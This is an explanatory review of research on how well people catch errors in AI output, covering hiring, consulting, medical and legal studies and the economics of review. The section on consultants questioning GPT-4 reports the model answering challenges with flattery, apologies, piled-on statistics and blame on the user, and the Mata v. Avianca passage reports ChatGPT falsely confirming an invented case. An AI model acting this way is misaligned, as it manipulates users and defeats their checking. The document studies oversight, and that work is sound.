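The largest experiment tested AI advice about decisions rather than AI-generated text. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, studied 1,411 hiring and banking professionals for the European Commission. They first had 528 members of the public act as applicants, who each added up numbers for five minutes and decided how much of a small loan to pay back. They then trained AI systems to predict from the applicants' personal details who would do well.

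A "generic" version of the AI used gender and nationality, and favoured men strongly and Germans slightly. A "fair" version used neither. Each professional chose between two applicants 12 times, with advice from the fair AI, the generic AI or neither, and was paid according to how well one of the chosen applicants had performed.

The professionals followed the fair AI and the generic AI equally often, but not very often. Even when the AI rated one applicant two grades higher than the other, they picked that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The advice still affected whom they chose. Professionals without AI tended to favour women. This preference disappeared with the fair AI and became a preference for men with the generic AI. The fair AI did not reduce nationality bias.

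Before the experiment, 60% of the professionals said they preferred German applicants, and people in each country tended to prefer their own nationals. These preferences influenced their choices about as much whether they used the fair AI, the generic AI or no AI. A reviewer who overrides a fair recommendation can therefore reintroduce a bias that the developers removed. Gaudeul and colleagues call the professionals' behaviour algorithm aversion (a tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is good) rather than automation bias.

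The experiment provides little evidence about whether people can find a hidden fault, because the researchers told the professionals that relying on the generic AI might lead them to discriminate. The professionals also had a financial reason not to correct the discrimination, since most would have earned more by always following either version of the AI than they did from their own choices. In the terms of Sterz and colleagues, they knew about the risk and could act on it, but the experiment gave them no incentive to do so.

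In follow-up interviews and workshops with 13 of the professionals, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. They also asked for better guidance on when to override the AI. The Commission's summary, EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), recommends monitoring the outcomes of AI-assisted decisions and giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases. This resembles Green's proposal to move the main check from the individual to the institution.

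### Consultants misled by GPT-4

Reviewers of generated text usually have to find errors without being told where they are. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2026) reports a 2023 experiment with 758 staff of the Boston Consulting Group, a management consultancy. About half worked on a task designed so that GPT-4, then the most capable model available, would get it wrong.

The consultants had to advise a fictional company on which of its brands had the most growth potential. They received a spreadsheet of financial data and notes from interviews with company insiders. The spreadsheet looked complete, but details in the interviews changed how a careful reader would interpret it. Given the instructions and both files, GPT-4 tended to reach the wrong conclusion. The consultants had a reason to be careful because good results could improve their bonuses.

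Without AI, 84.5% of the consultants recommended the right brand. With GPT-4 alone, 70.6% did, as did 60% of those who also received videos and documents on how to use GPT-4 well. The gap between the two AI groups could be due to chance, but the training did not protect the consultants from the error. The consultants with AI also worked faster, averaging about 31 minutes with GPT-4 alone and 26 with the training, compared with 38 without AI.

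Other consultants and business students then graded how clear and persuasive each recommendation was, without knowing the right answer. On a ten-point scale, the average score was 5.9 without AI, 6.9 with GPT-4 and 7.3 with GPT-4 and training. Access to GPT-4 raised the scores of both right and wrong recommendations. In a real consultancy where consultants used GPT-4, a manager acting as a second reviewer before the client saw the recommendations would receive more wrong answers, and those answers would be better written.

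The consultants used GPT-4 while doing the task, so the study didn't test review alone. It also used a single task, which the researchers designed to mislead one model. The result shows that highly qualified people can miss an error in their own field, but an employer can't use it to estimate how often such errors occur in ordinary work.

### Asking the AI whether it is right

Some consultants did question what GPT-4 told them. In *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*, an MIT Sloan article, Walsh describes a study of 72 Boston Consulting Group staff who tried to check GPT-4's answers on a similar task, choosing a clothing brand for investment. The researchers recorded 4,339 prompts and classified the replies.

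When a consultant questioned the recommendation, GPT-4 typically produced more statistics in support of it. If the consultant persisted, the replies included apologies, flattery and assurances of effort, but the recommendation stayed the same. Further challenges produced a wider mix of appeals to credibility, logic and emotion. One reply included an apology for the confusion, then put the blame on the consultant for not supplying financial data. Someone who checks an answer by questioning the model may mistake more text from the system that made the error for independent confirmation.

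Stackpole (2026) reports in the Harvard Business Review article *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* that the study included 244 consultants. The same number had GPT-4 in the brand experiment, so the 72 may be everyone in that group who challenged its answers. If so, only about 30% did, although others may have checked the figures without telling GPT-4.

The study is better evidence of how GPT-4 replied than of how those replies affected people. Walsh describes no comparison group that received neutral replies, and doesn't say how many consultants changed their minds. Stephen Downes, who writes about educational technology, doubts that the business case has a correct answer, but about 84% of the consultants who worked without AI in the brand experiment agreed on one brand. His objection that the model dates from 2023 is stronger, because developers can train a newer model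 to reconsider its answer when a user challenges it.

### Doctors given wrong diagnoses

Medical trials give clearer evidence because researchers can control which cases come with wrong advice. In a summer 2025 trial in Pakistan, 44 physicians each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its answers critically. They could choose to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations as well as their usual medical references. For half the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

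*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that physicians who received error-free recommendations put the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for those who received some wrong ones. The second group also scored 14 percentage points lower on the quality of their reasoning, after statistical adjustment. The trial's protocol, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), contains an analysis plan dated about three weeks before the trial began, which limits how freely the researchers could choose an analysis to suit the results.

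These averages understate the effect of a wrong recommendation because half of the second group's cases came with sound advice. If the physicians were right in 90.5% of the cases with sound advice, they must have been right in about 62% of those with wrong advice, which means they failed to overcome the error in almost four cases out of ten.

The trial can't show how many of those cases the physicians would have got wrong anyway, because the comparison group had correct advice instead of no advice. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) does include a comparison without advice. Thirteen family doctors in Spain held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. A tool built on GPT-4o followed every conversation and suggested diagnoses, but the doctors saw its suggestions in only about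 half of the consultations.

When the tool's main suggestion was wrong, doctors who could see it gave the same wrong diagnosis 55.8% of the time, compared with 38.8% for doctors who couldn't see it. So more than two-thirds of the apparent deference to the AI might have happened without it. The AI may have caused the 17-percentage-point difference, but the study was small enough that chance could also explain it. One of the researchers works for the company that makes the tool.

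Counting how often people agree with wrong advice therefore exaggerates the AI's influence, because some cases that mislead the AI would also mislead people working alone. How often this happens will depend on the work. In the letter-writing office, a clerk would rarely invent the same false refund policy as the AI, so nearly all such errors in approved letters would come from the AI's draft.

### How the AI presents its answer

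The experiment in Pakistan used errors written by researchers, whereas Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4's own errors in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 real cases from short descriptions and scans. One group had no AI. The others saw GPT-4's diagnosis in one of three formats: with little or no explanation, as a ranked list of five possibilities with short reasons, or with step-by-step reasoning.

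| What radiologists saw | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists who gave GPT-4's diagnosis when it was wrong | Gain in accuracy over no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, little or no explanation | 75% | 25–31% | 5.0 points (could be chance) |
| Ranked list of five | 65% for the first item | 63–80% for the first item | 2.5 points (could be chance) |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 30% | 12.2 points |

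The ranges depend on whether the explanation was also wrong. The ranked list had the worst results, although doctors are trained to compare several possible diagnoses. GPT-4's first choice was wrong in seven of the 20 cases. In three of those seven, the right diagnosis was further down the list, but radiologists still tended to choose the first item.

Step-by-step reasoning gave the largest gain, and Spitzer and colleagues conclude that it helps physicians find and correct errors, but their results support this only weakly. Radiologists rejected wrong diagnoses about as often with almost no explanation as with step-by-step reasoning. GPT-4 was also right more often when it produced step-by-step reasoning, so part of the gain may come from better advice. The step-by-step format no longer had a significant advantage when the analysis included only cases that GPT-4 got right in every format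 or wrong in every format. But that analysis leaves out the cases in which the format could have made the most difference.

Explanations may also fail to help when the model's answer is biased. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that a model's suggestions improved the diagnoses of less experienced doctors but not those of specialists. Biased answers removed much of the benefit, and additional step-by-step reasoning did not restore it.

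### Experience and trust

Experienced reviewers catch more AI errors, but they also follow wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of research on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms. The radiologists thought they were using a new AI product, but the researchers had chosen its suggestions. They made the first ten correct to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 wrong.

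When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms graded correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. These drops are much larger than the one in the trial in Pakistan. One likely reason is that grading a mammogram is a matter of judgment, with nothing to look up, whereas the physicians in Pakistan could consult other references. The ten correct suggestions at the start may also have made the radiologists less careful, and a mostly reliable AI would have the same effect in an office.

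The Dratsch experiment did not involve generated text. *Augmentation or erosion?* suggests that fluent text could make automation bias worse, but none of the studies it identified tested this directly. A direct test would show two groups the same wrong conclusion, to one as a bare result and to the other in confident prose. The consultants' more persuasive wrong recommendations make the idea plausible but don't prove it.

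Wrong advice was common in all these medical experiments. The advice was wrong in half of the cases for the misled physicians in Pakistan and in between a fifth and a third of the cases for the American radiologists. If only one draft in a hundred is wrong, a reviewer has much less reason to stay alert, in line with Bainbridge's argument about monitoring. Detection rates at work could therefore be lower than in these experiments. They could also be higher for errors that a reviewer can look up and has time to.

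### Invented citations in court

Courts offer evidence from real work about an error that is unusually easy to check. A language model asked for legal precedents may invent a decision, complete with a case name, court and date. Anyone with access to a legal database can look for the case, and lawyers already have a duty to do so.

In *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 in June 2023 for filing a brief with fake cases generated by ChatGPT. One of the lawyers had tried to check whether a case was real, but he did so by asking ChatGPT, which replied that it was.

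In *Lacey v. State Farm*, a 2025 California case, a lawyer used AI to prepare an outline and sent it to colleagues at another firm, who put it into a brief. About nine of the brief's 27 citations were wrong, and at least two of the cases did not exist. Several qualified people had handled the brief, but nobody at either firm had checked the citations, and each person could assume that someone else had. The retired judge who considered the brief wrote that the citations had persuaded, or at least intrigued, him until he looked them up. He ordered the firms to pay about $31,000.

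Some judges now consider fines too weak. In July 2025 a federal judge in Alabama publicly reprimanded three lawyers over invented citations, removed them from the case and referred them to the state bar. By November 2025, a public database kept by the legal researcher Damien Charlotin listed more than 500 decisions worldwide that dealt with AI-invented material. Many involved people representing themselves, so the total is not a count of lawyers' mistakes.

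A count like this can't show how often lawyers catch AI errors, because it includes only the errors that reached a court and that someone there noticed. Suppose AI put invented citations into 1,000 draft filings. If lawyers removed them from 500 and courts found them in the other 500, the lawyers' detection rate would be 50%. If there were 10,000 such drafts and lawyers corrected 9,500, the rate would be 95%, but the database would still list 500 filings. Invented citations that neither the judge nor the opposing lawyer noticed would lower the rate by an unknown amount.

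The count may also rise even as lawyers become more careful, because more of them use AI or because judges check more citations. The cases do show that some lawyers skip even a simple check, despite their professional duties and the threat of punishment.

### Marking doubtful passages

Reviewers find more errors when something directs their attention to the right place. In a 2026 trial, 72 physicians with AI training diagnosed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, a much newer model than those in most of the other experiments. The researchers had put serious errors into three of the recommendations. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, plus an accuracy score and a traffic light for each recommendation. The score averaged ratings from three AI models from different families.

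*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports that these cues raised diagnostic reasoning scores by 7.6 percentage points, with a plausible range from 1.4 to 13.9. That is about half of the 14-point loss in the earlier trial in Pakistan, though the trials used different models and may not be directly comparable. The physicians received both kinds of cue together, so it's unclear which kind helped. The published summary gives no figure for any extra time the cues took.

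The newer model matters less here than it might seem, because the researchers wrote the errors themselves. Three models can easily flag a deliberately corrupted recommendation. But if all three make the same mistake as ChatGPT, the light will be green, and the physician may check less carefully than with no light at all.

Highlighting also helps people catch errors in ordinary business text, according to Chakraborty (2024) in *Enhancing AI accuracy by nudging users to catch generative AI errors*. In an experiment by the consultancy Accenture and MIT, 140 Accenture research staff wrote two executive summaries from ChatGPT output. One group saw highlights on correct passages, possible errors and omissions, a second saw them only on errors and omissions, and a third saw none. The fullest highlighting helped people find more errors and omissions but slowed them down, and Chakraborty considers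 highlighting only errors and omissions the best compromise. He gives no numbers for either effect. He is Accenture's chief responsible AI officer, and Accenture sponsors parts of Fortune, which published the article.

All three groups gave similar answers when asked whether they had become more aware of the errors to look for, so highlighting may help only while it is on the screen. The highlights came from a hypothetical tool, and a real one would have to find the doubtful passages itself.

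How good the tool must be depends on how carefully reviewers check the text it leaves unmarked. Suppose the letter-writing office has ten faulty drafts a day and its reviewers catch six without highlighting. With highlighting, they catch 90% of the errors in marked drafts but only 30% in unmarked ones, because they relax when they see no mark. If the tool marks seven of the faulty drafts, the reviewers catch about seven. If it marks only four, they catch between five and six, fewer than without the tool. With these figures, the tool has to mark more than half of the faulty drafts to help. The missed alerts in the prescribing experiment described earlier had a similar effect.

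### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

Reviewers can also commit to their own view before seeing the AI's. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026), 185 second-year medical students ranked possible diagnoses, then used an AI chatbot and ranked them again. A teacher can compare the two rankings to see who abandoned a correct diagnosis and who corrected a wrong one. Testing whether judging first also improves the final answer would require comparing these students with others who see the AI's answer from the start.

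The extra time depends on how much of the task the reviewer does before seeing the AI draft. A clerk who wrote a full letter first would spend 24 minutes and save no time. She could instead spend two minutes reading the complaint and noting what the company owes the customer. For 200 letters a day, this would take almost seven hours, or nearly one extra clerk. The note would help her notice a wrong refund but not a wrong date in a paragraph she hadn't thought about.

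### Planting known errors

The medical trials show that planting errors is a way to measure how well reviewers catch them. None of the trials tested whether planting errors in daily work over months keeps reviewers alert. Mitchell and colleagues hope it will, but Bainbridge's warning about trust puts that in doubt.

If the letter-writing office adds five faulty drafts to its 200 each day, and each letter takes seven minutes to review, the reviewers together spend only 35 more minutes a day. After 40 working days the company would have 200 test results, enough to estimate fairly precisely how often reviewers catch those kinds of error. Somebody would also have to write convincing errors and make sure that none of the planted drafts reached a customer.

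### Checking against outside sources

The persuasion study recommends checking facts outside the chat, and *Mata v. Avianca* shows why. It also suggests "judge agents", separate AI systems that criticise the first system's output. The traffic light in the 2026 trial worked on a similar principle and is the best evidence so far for this approach. However, a second AI model's criticism is only another opinion, so it can't settle a question the way a legal database or a customer's account record can.

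The time an outside check takes depends on the claim. Checking that a cited case exists may take a minute or two, but a lawyer has to read the case to find out whether it supports the argument. A firm that checks only whether cases exist will catch invented ones but miss real ones that the AI has misdescribed. An office could save time by having software attach the relevant policy and account record to each draft, so that the clerk can check the draft against them without having to search. That would meet part of what Sterz and colleagues call epistemic access. None of these experiments measured how much it would raise detection.

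### A field study that could settle the question

An employer could test how well review works by running an experiment on its own output. The letter-writing office might randomly assign each AI draft to ordinary review or to review with the customer's record attached. Experts would then check a random sample of letters from each group without knowing what the reviewer had decided. The sample would have to include approved letters, because those contain the errors that reviewers missed. If the experts checked the letters before they were sent, they could correct any mistakes they found before those reached customers.

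A third set of letters should come from clerks working without AI, to show whether customers now receive fewer errors. The study should also record false alarms and the time spent on each letter, and run for several months because reviewers' attention may fade. Reviewers should not know which letters the experts will check, or they may take more care over those.

The main obstacle is that errors are rare. To distinguish reliably between detection rates of 60% and 75%, the company would need about 150 faulty drafts under each arrangement. If 5% of drafts are faulty, that means 3,000 letters for each, or 6,000 in total. At ten minutes per letter, the experts would need 1,000 hours, not counting the letters written without AI. If only 1% of drafts are faulty, they would need 5,000 hours. The study would also need many reviewers, because with only three, the results would mostly reflect how good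 those three are.

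## Does a person working with AI do better than AI alone?

Reviewers can catch most of an AI system's mistakes and still make its work worse overall, because they also change correct answers. To find out whether review improves the work, a company has to compare the reviewed output with what people would have produced alone and what the AI would have produced alone.

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) use "augmentation" in a performance sense, to mean that a person working with AI outperforms the person alone. They use "human-AI synergy" only when the pair outperforms both the person alone and the AI alone. Suppose clerks get 80 of 100 letters right on their own, the AI gets 95 right, and clerks who edit the AI's drafts get 90 right. The AI has improved the clerks' performance, but the company would send out half as many faulty letters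 if it used the drafts unedited.

Where the law requires a person to decide, AI alone is not an option, so augmentation is the relevant test. But an employer who says that a reviewer makes the AI's output more accurate is claiming that the pair beats AI alone. If that claim is false, accuracy is a reason to automate the task fully, and a reviewer has to be justified by responsibility or the seriousness of particular errors.

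### What 106 experiments found

Vaccaro and colleagues gathered 370 results from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. To combine results from different tasks, they used Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation (roughly, how far individual scores typically lie from the average). On a test with a standard deviation of ten points, a g of 0.5 is a difference of five points.

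On average, the experiments showed augmentation but not synergy. People with AI beat people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, or 6.4 points on that test. But they did worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone by 0.23 standard deviations, or 2.3 points, with a plausible range from 0.07 to 0.39 standard deviations.

The average combines two opposite results. Where people were better than the AI, the pair beat both by 0.46. Where the AI was better, the pair fell short of it by 0.54. One set of experiments found both outcomes using the same screen layout and an AI that was right 73% of the time in each task. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 55% and people with AI scored 69%, four points below the AI. In classifying pictures of birds, people alone scored 81% and people with AI scored 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task can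 also tell when to trust the AI, which fits the results, but they did not test it.

The type of task also mattered. In decision tasks, where people choose from a fixed set of options, the pair did worse than the better of the two working alone, by 0.27. In creation tasks, such as writing text or making images, the pair did better by 0.19. The difference between the two kinds of task is statistically reliable, but the gain in creation tasks could be due to chance, because only 34 of the 370 results came from them. These results only weakly support the popular belief that people and AI do best together in creative work.

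In more than 95% of the systems, the AI gave its input and a person made the final decision. That is close to how review works in an office, but other arrangements are almost untested. Only three experiments divided the task between the person and the AI in advance. Participants may also have had too little chance to learn. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed the same studies and found that most omitted features that help people learn, such as telling them how their decisions turned out. There is tentative evidence that the pair did somewhat better in studies that gave this feedback.

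The loss may also vary with the date of the study. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on supervising advanced AI, points out that Vaccaro and colleagues found no overall gain or loss when they counted only studies from 2022 and 2023.

### Newer experiments with generative AI

The same three researchers have since repeated the exercise for generative AI. In *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), they used AI agents to find the studies, read them and extract the numbers. In the October 2026 run, people with AI beat people alone by 0.53 but fell short of whichever did better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.35. Excluding the most unusual experiments reduced this shortfall to 0.20.

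The second figure comes from only 54 experiments, because most researchers still don't measure the AI alone. The automated method also needs more checking. The researchers examined 30 papers at each stage themselves, and a second AI model matched 83% of the decisions on which papers to include after a full reading. Because the analysis covers only peer-reviewed work, it probably lags behind the newest models. Still, it draws on an almost entirely different set of studies from the first analysis and reaches the same broad result.

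In the newer studies, results were better where people and AI divided the work. The experiments also differ in many other ways, so this correlation doesn't prove that dividing the work helps, but it is a reason to test it.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) examined how much combining human and AI answers could improve accuracy. GPT-5-mini and more than 420 online participants answered questions on general knowledge, long documents and detecting deception. The AI was right 68.9% of the time, and the participants' majority answer was right 49.9% of the time. When software chose between the two answers based on how confident each side was, accuracy rose only to 69.3%.

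The AI was wrong and the participants right on only 8.9% of the questions, so even a perfect choice of which questions to hand over would have raised the score to just under 78%. The AI was also about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right, so its confidence was a poor guide to that choice. When participants instead saw the AI's two most likely answers on the questions where it was least confident, they scored 38.3%, against 37.7% for the AI alone. They improved mainly by adopting correct suggestions, and did not reliably improve where the AI was wrong. The participants were not specialists, and experts might have correctly answered more of the questions the AI missed.

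A person working with AI can do better than either alone. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), participants decided how much stock to order. Everyone, including the language model working alone, had recommendations from conventional optimisation software. People who also had the language model's advice scored about 10% higher than either people without that advice or the model alone, whichever did better, and the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. The result is an average over only three versions of the ordering problem, but it shows that the losses found elsewhere are not inevitable.

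In creative writing, one experiment suggests that a person working with AI may add variety rather than quality. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested short stories that went through planning, writing, and two rounds of review and revision. Independent raters gave the all-AI stories 5.10 out of 7 for creativity and the all-human stories 4.35, but the human stories were far more varied. Putting a person into one role did not significantly change the creativity of the finished story compared with AI alone, but it made the stories more varied if the person planned, wrote or revised. A person who only commented on the AI's drafts made almost no difference to variety.

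A publisher might want that variety, while a company that answers complaints probably wants to send similar letters in similar cases. The experiment used GPT-4 Turbo, a model from 2023, and a newer model might produce less uniform stories.

### When review makes good output worse

The letter-writing office shows why reviewers who reduce the number of errors can start adding to it when the AI improves. The office produces 1,000 AI drafts in a five-day week, of which 50 are faulty. Its reviewers catch and correct 60% of the faulty drafts. They also needlessly rewrite 10% of the sound drafts. Suppose that one in five of these rewrites introduces a mistake, such as a wrong date, so the reviewers spoil 2% of the sound drafts. They miss 20 faulty drafts and spoil 19 sound ones, so 39 faulty letters go out instead of 50.

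Then the company buys a better model, which produces only ten faulty drafts a week. The reviewers miss four of these and spoil about 20 of the 990 sound drafts. Customers now receive about 24 faulty letters a week, compared with ten if nobody reviewed the drafts.

The point at which review stops helping follows from three quantities. Let *e* be the share of drafts that are faulty, *d* the detection rate, and *f* the false alarm rate, counting only false alarms that spoil a draft. Review removes a share *e* × *d* of faulty letters and adds a share (1 − *e*) × *f*. These are equal when

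*e* = *f* / (*d* + *f*).

With *d* at 60% and *f* at 2%, the break-even error rate is 0.02 / 0.62, or about 3.2%. Review reduces the number of faulty letters if more than 3.2% of drafts are faulty, and increases it if fewer are. This is the condition the aircraft mechanic had to meet before overruling the Assistant, rearranged to give an error rate.

Telling reviewers to be more suspicious can make the output worse, even if they catch more errors. If a warning raises their detection rate to 84% but triples their needless rewrites, as in the earlier example, they spoil 6% of the sound drafts. With the original model, they would miss only eight faulty letters a week but create 57, for a total of 65. Their break-even rate is 6.7%, which is above the model's error rate, so they add more errors than they remove.

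Reviewers would probably interfere less as the drafts improved, but they might also read less carefully. Suppose that with the better model they catch only 30% of the faulty drafts and spoil 0.5% of the sound ones. They would miss seven faulty drafts and spoil about five sound ones, so 12 faulty letters would go out instead of ten. A more promising remedy is to have reviewers check any change against the customer's record before the letter goes out, since that lowers *f* without lowering *d*.

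### When some errors cost more than others

Counting faulty letters treats every mistake as equally bad. Suppose each fault in the AI's drafts is a false promise that costs the company £500, while each letter that a reviewer spoils costs £20 to put right. Review then saves money as long as the 60% of faulty drafts that reviewers catch would have cost more than the 2% of sound drafts that they spoil. The break-even error rate falls from 3.2% to about 0.13%, or one faulty draft in 750. This calculation leaves out the reviewers' pay.

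This calculation has to use the detection rate for the expensive errors. If reviewers notice most typing errors but only one false promise in ten, the break-even rate for false promises is about 0.8%, six times as high. Vaccaro and colleagues similarly argue that in radiology and bail decisions, it may be worth keeping people who prevent rare but very serious errors, even if AI is more accurate and cheaper on average.

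In breast cancer screening, some errors do much more harm than others. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) compared this with a system in which AI decided whether one or two radiologists should read each examination and also helped them find suspicious areas. The trial, known as MASAI, randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to one of the two methods.

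Screening with AI found 80.5% of the cancers, compared with 73.8% for standard double reading. Both methods correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer. Cancers that appeared between screening rounds, or within two years of the last one, affected 1.55 women per 1,000 with AI and 1.76 without. That difference could be due to chance, but the result met the trial's standard for showing that AI-supported screening was not unacceptably worse. In earlier results from the trial, reported in ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026), the radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%.

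These rates imply that, for every 1,000 women, AI-supported screening found about six cancers and raised about 15 false alarms. Telling every woman that she was healthy would produce fewer errors, but nobody would accept that because missing a cancer is far worse than calling back a healthy woman for more tests.

The trial is strong evidence that AI can replace some second readings without making screening worse. It had no group whose mammograms only the AI read, so it can't show whether the remaining radiologists improve on the AI's results. In the chest X-ray experiment by Agarwal and co-authors, which Autor and Manyika describe, access to the AI did not improve radiologists' performance on average, so it did not even augment their work. The MASAI system helped determine how many people would read each image, whereas the chest X-ray tool only gave advice. That may help explain the different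 results, but the tasks and tools also differed. Neither study used generative AI.

### Physicians with a language model, and the model alone

Trials with language models more directly compare people alone, AI alone and the two together. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), 50 American physicians worked through difficult written cases, and half of the physicians had GPT-4 as well as their usual references. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, the median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. That last comparison was a secondary analysis with a wide margin of error, but it raised the question of why the physicians who used GPT-4 gained so little from it.

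*A typology of physician input approaches to using AI chatbots* examined the chat logs from two trials and found that no style of input, from pasting the whole case to searching with a few words, was associated with higher scores. This counts against one explanation for the results, that the physicians did not know how to question a chatbot. Some had typed only short queries, whereas the model working alone received the entire case. The way physicians interpreted the answers may have mattered more than what they typed.

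*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) tested whether design could fix the problem, using a version of GPT-4 that made its own assessment, compared it with the physician's, and set out where the two agreed and disagreed. The 70 physicians who took part scored 85% when they saw the AI's opinion first and 82% when they gave their own first, compared with 75% without AI. The paper gives two figures for the AI alone, 87% and 90%. The AI's lead over physicians with AI was not statistically significant, but the comparison used only 30 AI answers. The design therefore produced augmentation and may have closed most of the gap to the AI, but it didn't produce synergy.

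Some evidence goes against the advice to judge before seeing the AI's answer. Physicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored about nine points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps than those who judged first. A review of 52 clinical studies, whose abstract appears in HIFA's *Human-AI teaming in healthcare*, also found larger benefits when clinicians saw the case and the AI's output together. However, if the AI is usually right, people who follow it more closely will score higher whether or not they can catch its mistakes. Judging first could still be better for oversight even if it lowers the average score.

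Results are similar for patient management. In a trial described in *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, 92 physicians decided how to treat patients in five written cases. Those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher than those without it but took about two minutes longer per case. *AI Consilium* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for AI second opinions, notes that the physicians with GPT-4 did not automatically outperform GPT-4 alone. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed ten studies and also found that adding a clinician did not always improve on the model.

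Physicians may lose the AI's advantage by rejecting good advice as well as by accepting bad advice. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), physicians whose own answer was wrong adopted the model's correct answer 64% of the time. When they were right and the model was wrong, they kept their own answer 65% of the time. Adding a citation that supported the model's answer raised the rate at which they adopted its correct answers from 34% to 77%, but lowered the rate at which they kept their own correct answers from 92% to 35%. The citation made physicians more willing to follow the model without making them better at telling when it was right.

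Most of this evidence comes from tests of GPT-4 on written cases that supply all the facts. In a clinic, the physician also has to examine the patient and decide which facts to record, so a score of 90% on prepared cases does not show that a model could do that work alone.

### Testing a current model

In MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*, Vaccaro recommends that organisations run randomised experiments comparing people alone, AI alone and the two together. Most employers could do this without a laboratory. When workers review AI drafts, the draft before review is the result for AI alone, so the letter-writing office only has to save each draft next to the version it sent.

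Experts would then compare the two versions without knowing which was which, and assign a cost to each mistake. They could skip letters that the reviewers left unchanged, because review made those no better or worse, whereas a study of detection rates would have to include them.

With the original model, reviewers would correct about 30 letters and spoil about 19 in a week of 1,000 drafts, a difference that could easily be due to chance. After ten weeks, they would have corrected about 300 and spoilt about 190, which would be clear evidence that review helps. The experts would have to judge about 1,250 changed letters. Letters from clerks working without AI would again provide the comparison with people alone.

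Almost all existing experiments leave the final decision on every case to a person, so another group should test a division of labour. The AI could answer routine complaints alone while clerks write the replies to disputed ones from scratch. The company would have to repeat the comparison whenever it changed models, because a fall in the error rate from 5% to 1% would reverse the result.

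## Can human review keep pace with AI output?

The time spent reviewing AI output can cancel out the time AI saves. Suppose a consultant needs 60 minutes to write a short report. With AI, she spends 5 minutes on the prompt and 15 on reviewing the draft. She rejects 30% of the drafts and writes those reports herself, which adds an average of 18 minutes per report. A report now takes her 38 minutes on average instead of 60.

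If a careful check takes 40 minutes, her average time rises to 63 minutes and she would be quicker without AI. Even if a better AI never produced a draft she had to reject, prompting and careful checking would still take 45 minutes, so AI could save her at most a quarter of her time unless checking also became faster.

She can save far more time by checking less. Suppose the 15-minute review catches every faulty draft, while a 5-minute skim catches only a third of them. If she skims, she rewrites 10% of the reports instead of 30%, and the average report takes 16 minutes. That is 22 minutes less than with the full review, but one in five of the reports she sends out is faulty. Skimming saves time overall unless each of those faulty reports takes more than 110 minutes to fix. If the client has to deal with the faults, then at least until the client notices them, skimming saves her time however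 long they take to fix.

Tate and Yang, in *‘Like drinking from a firehose’*, describe a similar imbalance in offices. Someone with no expertise in a subject can generate a plausible 50-page report in 15 to 30 minutes, and an expert then spends hours correcting it. Writers used to do about 80% of the work and reviewers 20%, and Tate and Yang think AI has reversed those shares. Reviewers who can't keep up sometimes let reports through. This account comes from an industry panel discussion, and nobody timed the work.

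### Two costs that fall at different speeds

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, build a model of the whole economy around this incentive. They give every task two costs. The cost to automate it is the task's complexity divided by the product of computing power and available knowledge, so it falls as either grows. The cost to verify the result is

*cost to verify* = *wage* × *feedback time* / *experience*.

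Feedback time is how long it takes to find out whether an output was right, from milliseconds for some programming errors to years for an investment. Catalini and colleagues count all of this time, not only the minutes spent reading, because the person who approved the output remains liable until the result is known. Experienced reviewers can often predict the result, but they also earn more. For a task with a feedback time of four hours, a novice with one unit of experience who earns £30 an hour costs £120. An expert with two units halves the time to two hours, so she costs £100 if she earns £50 an hour, but £160 if she earns £80.

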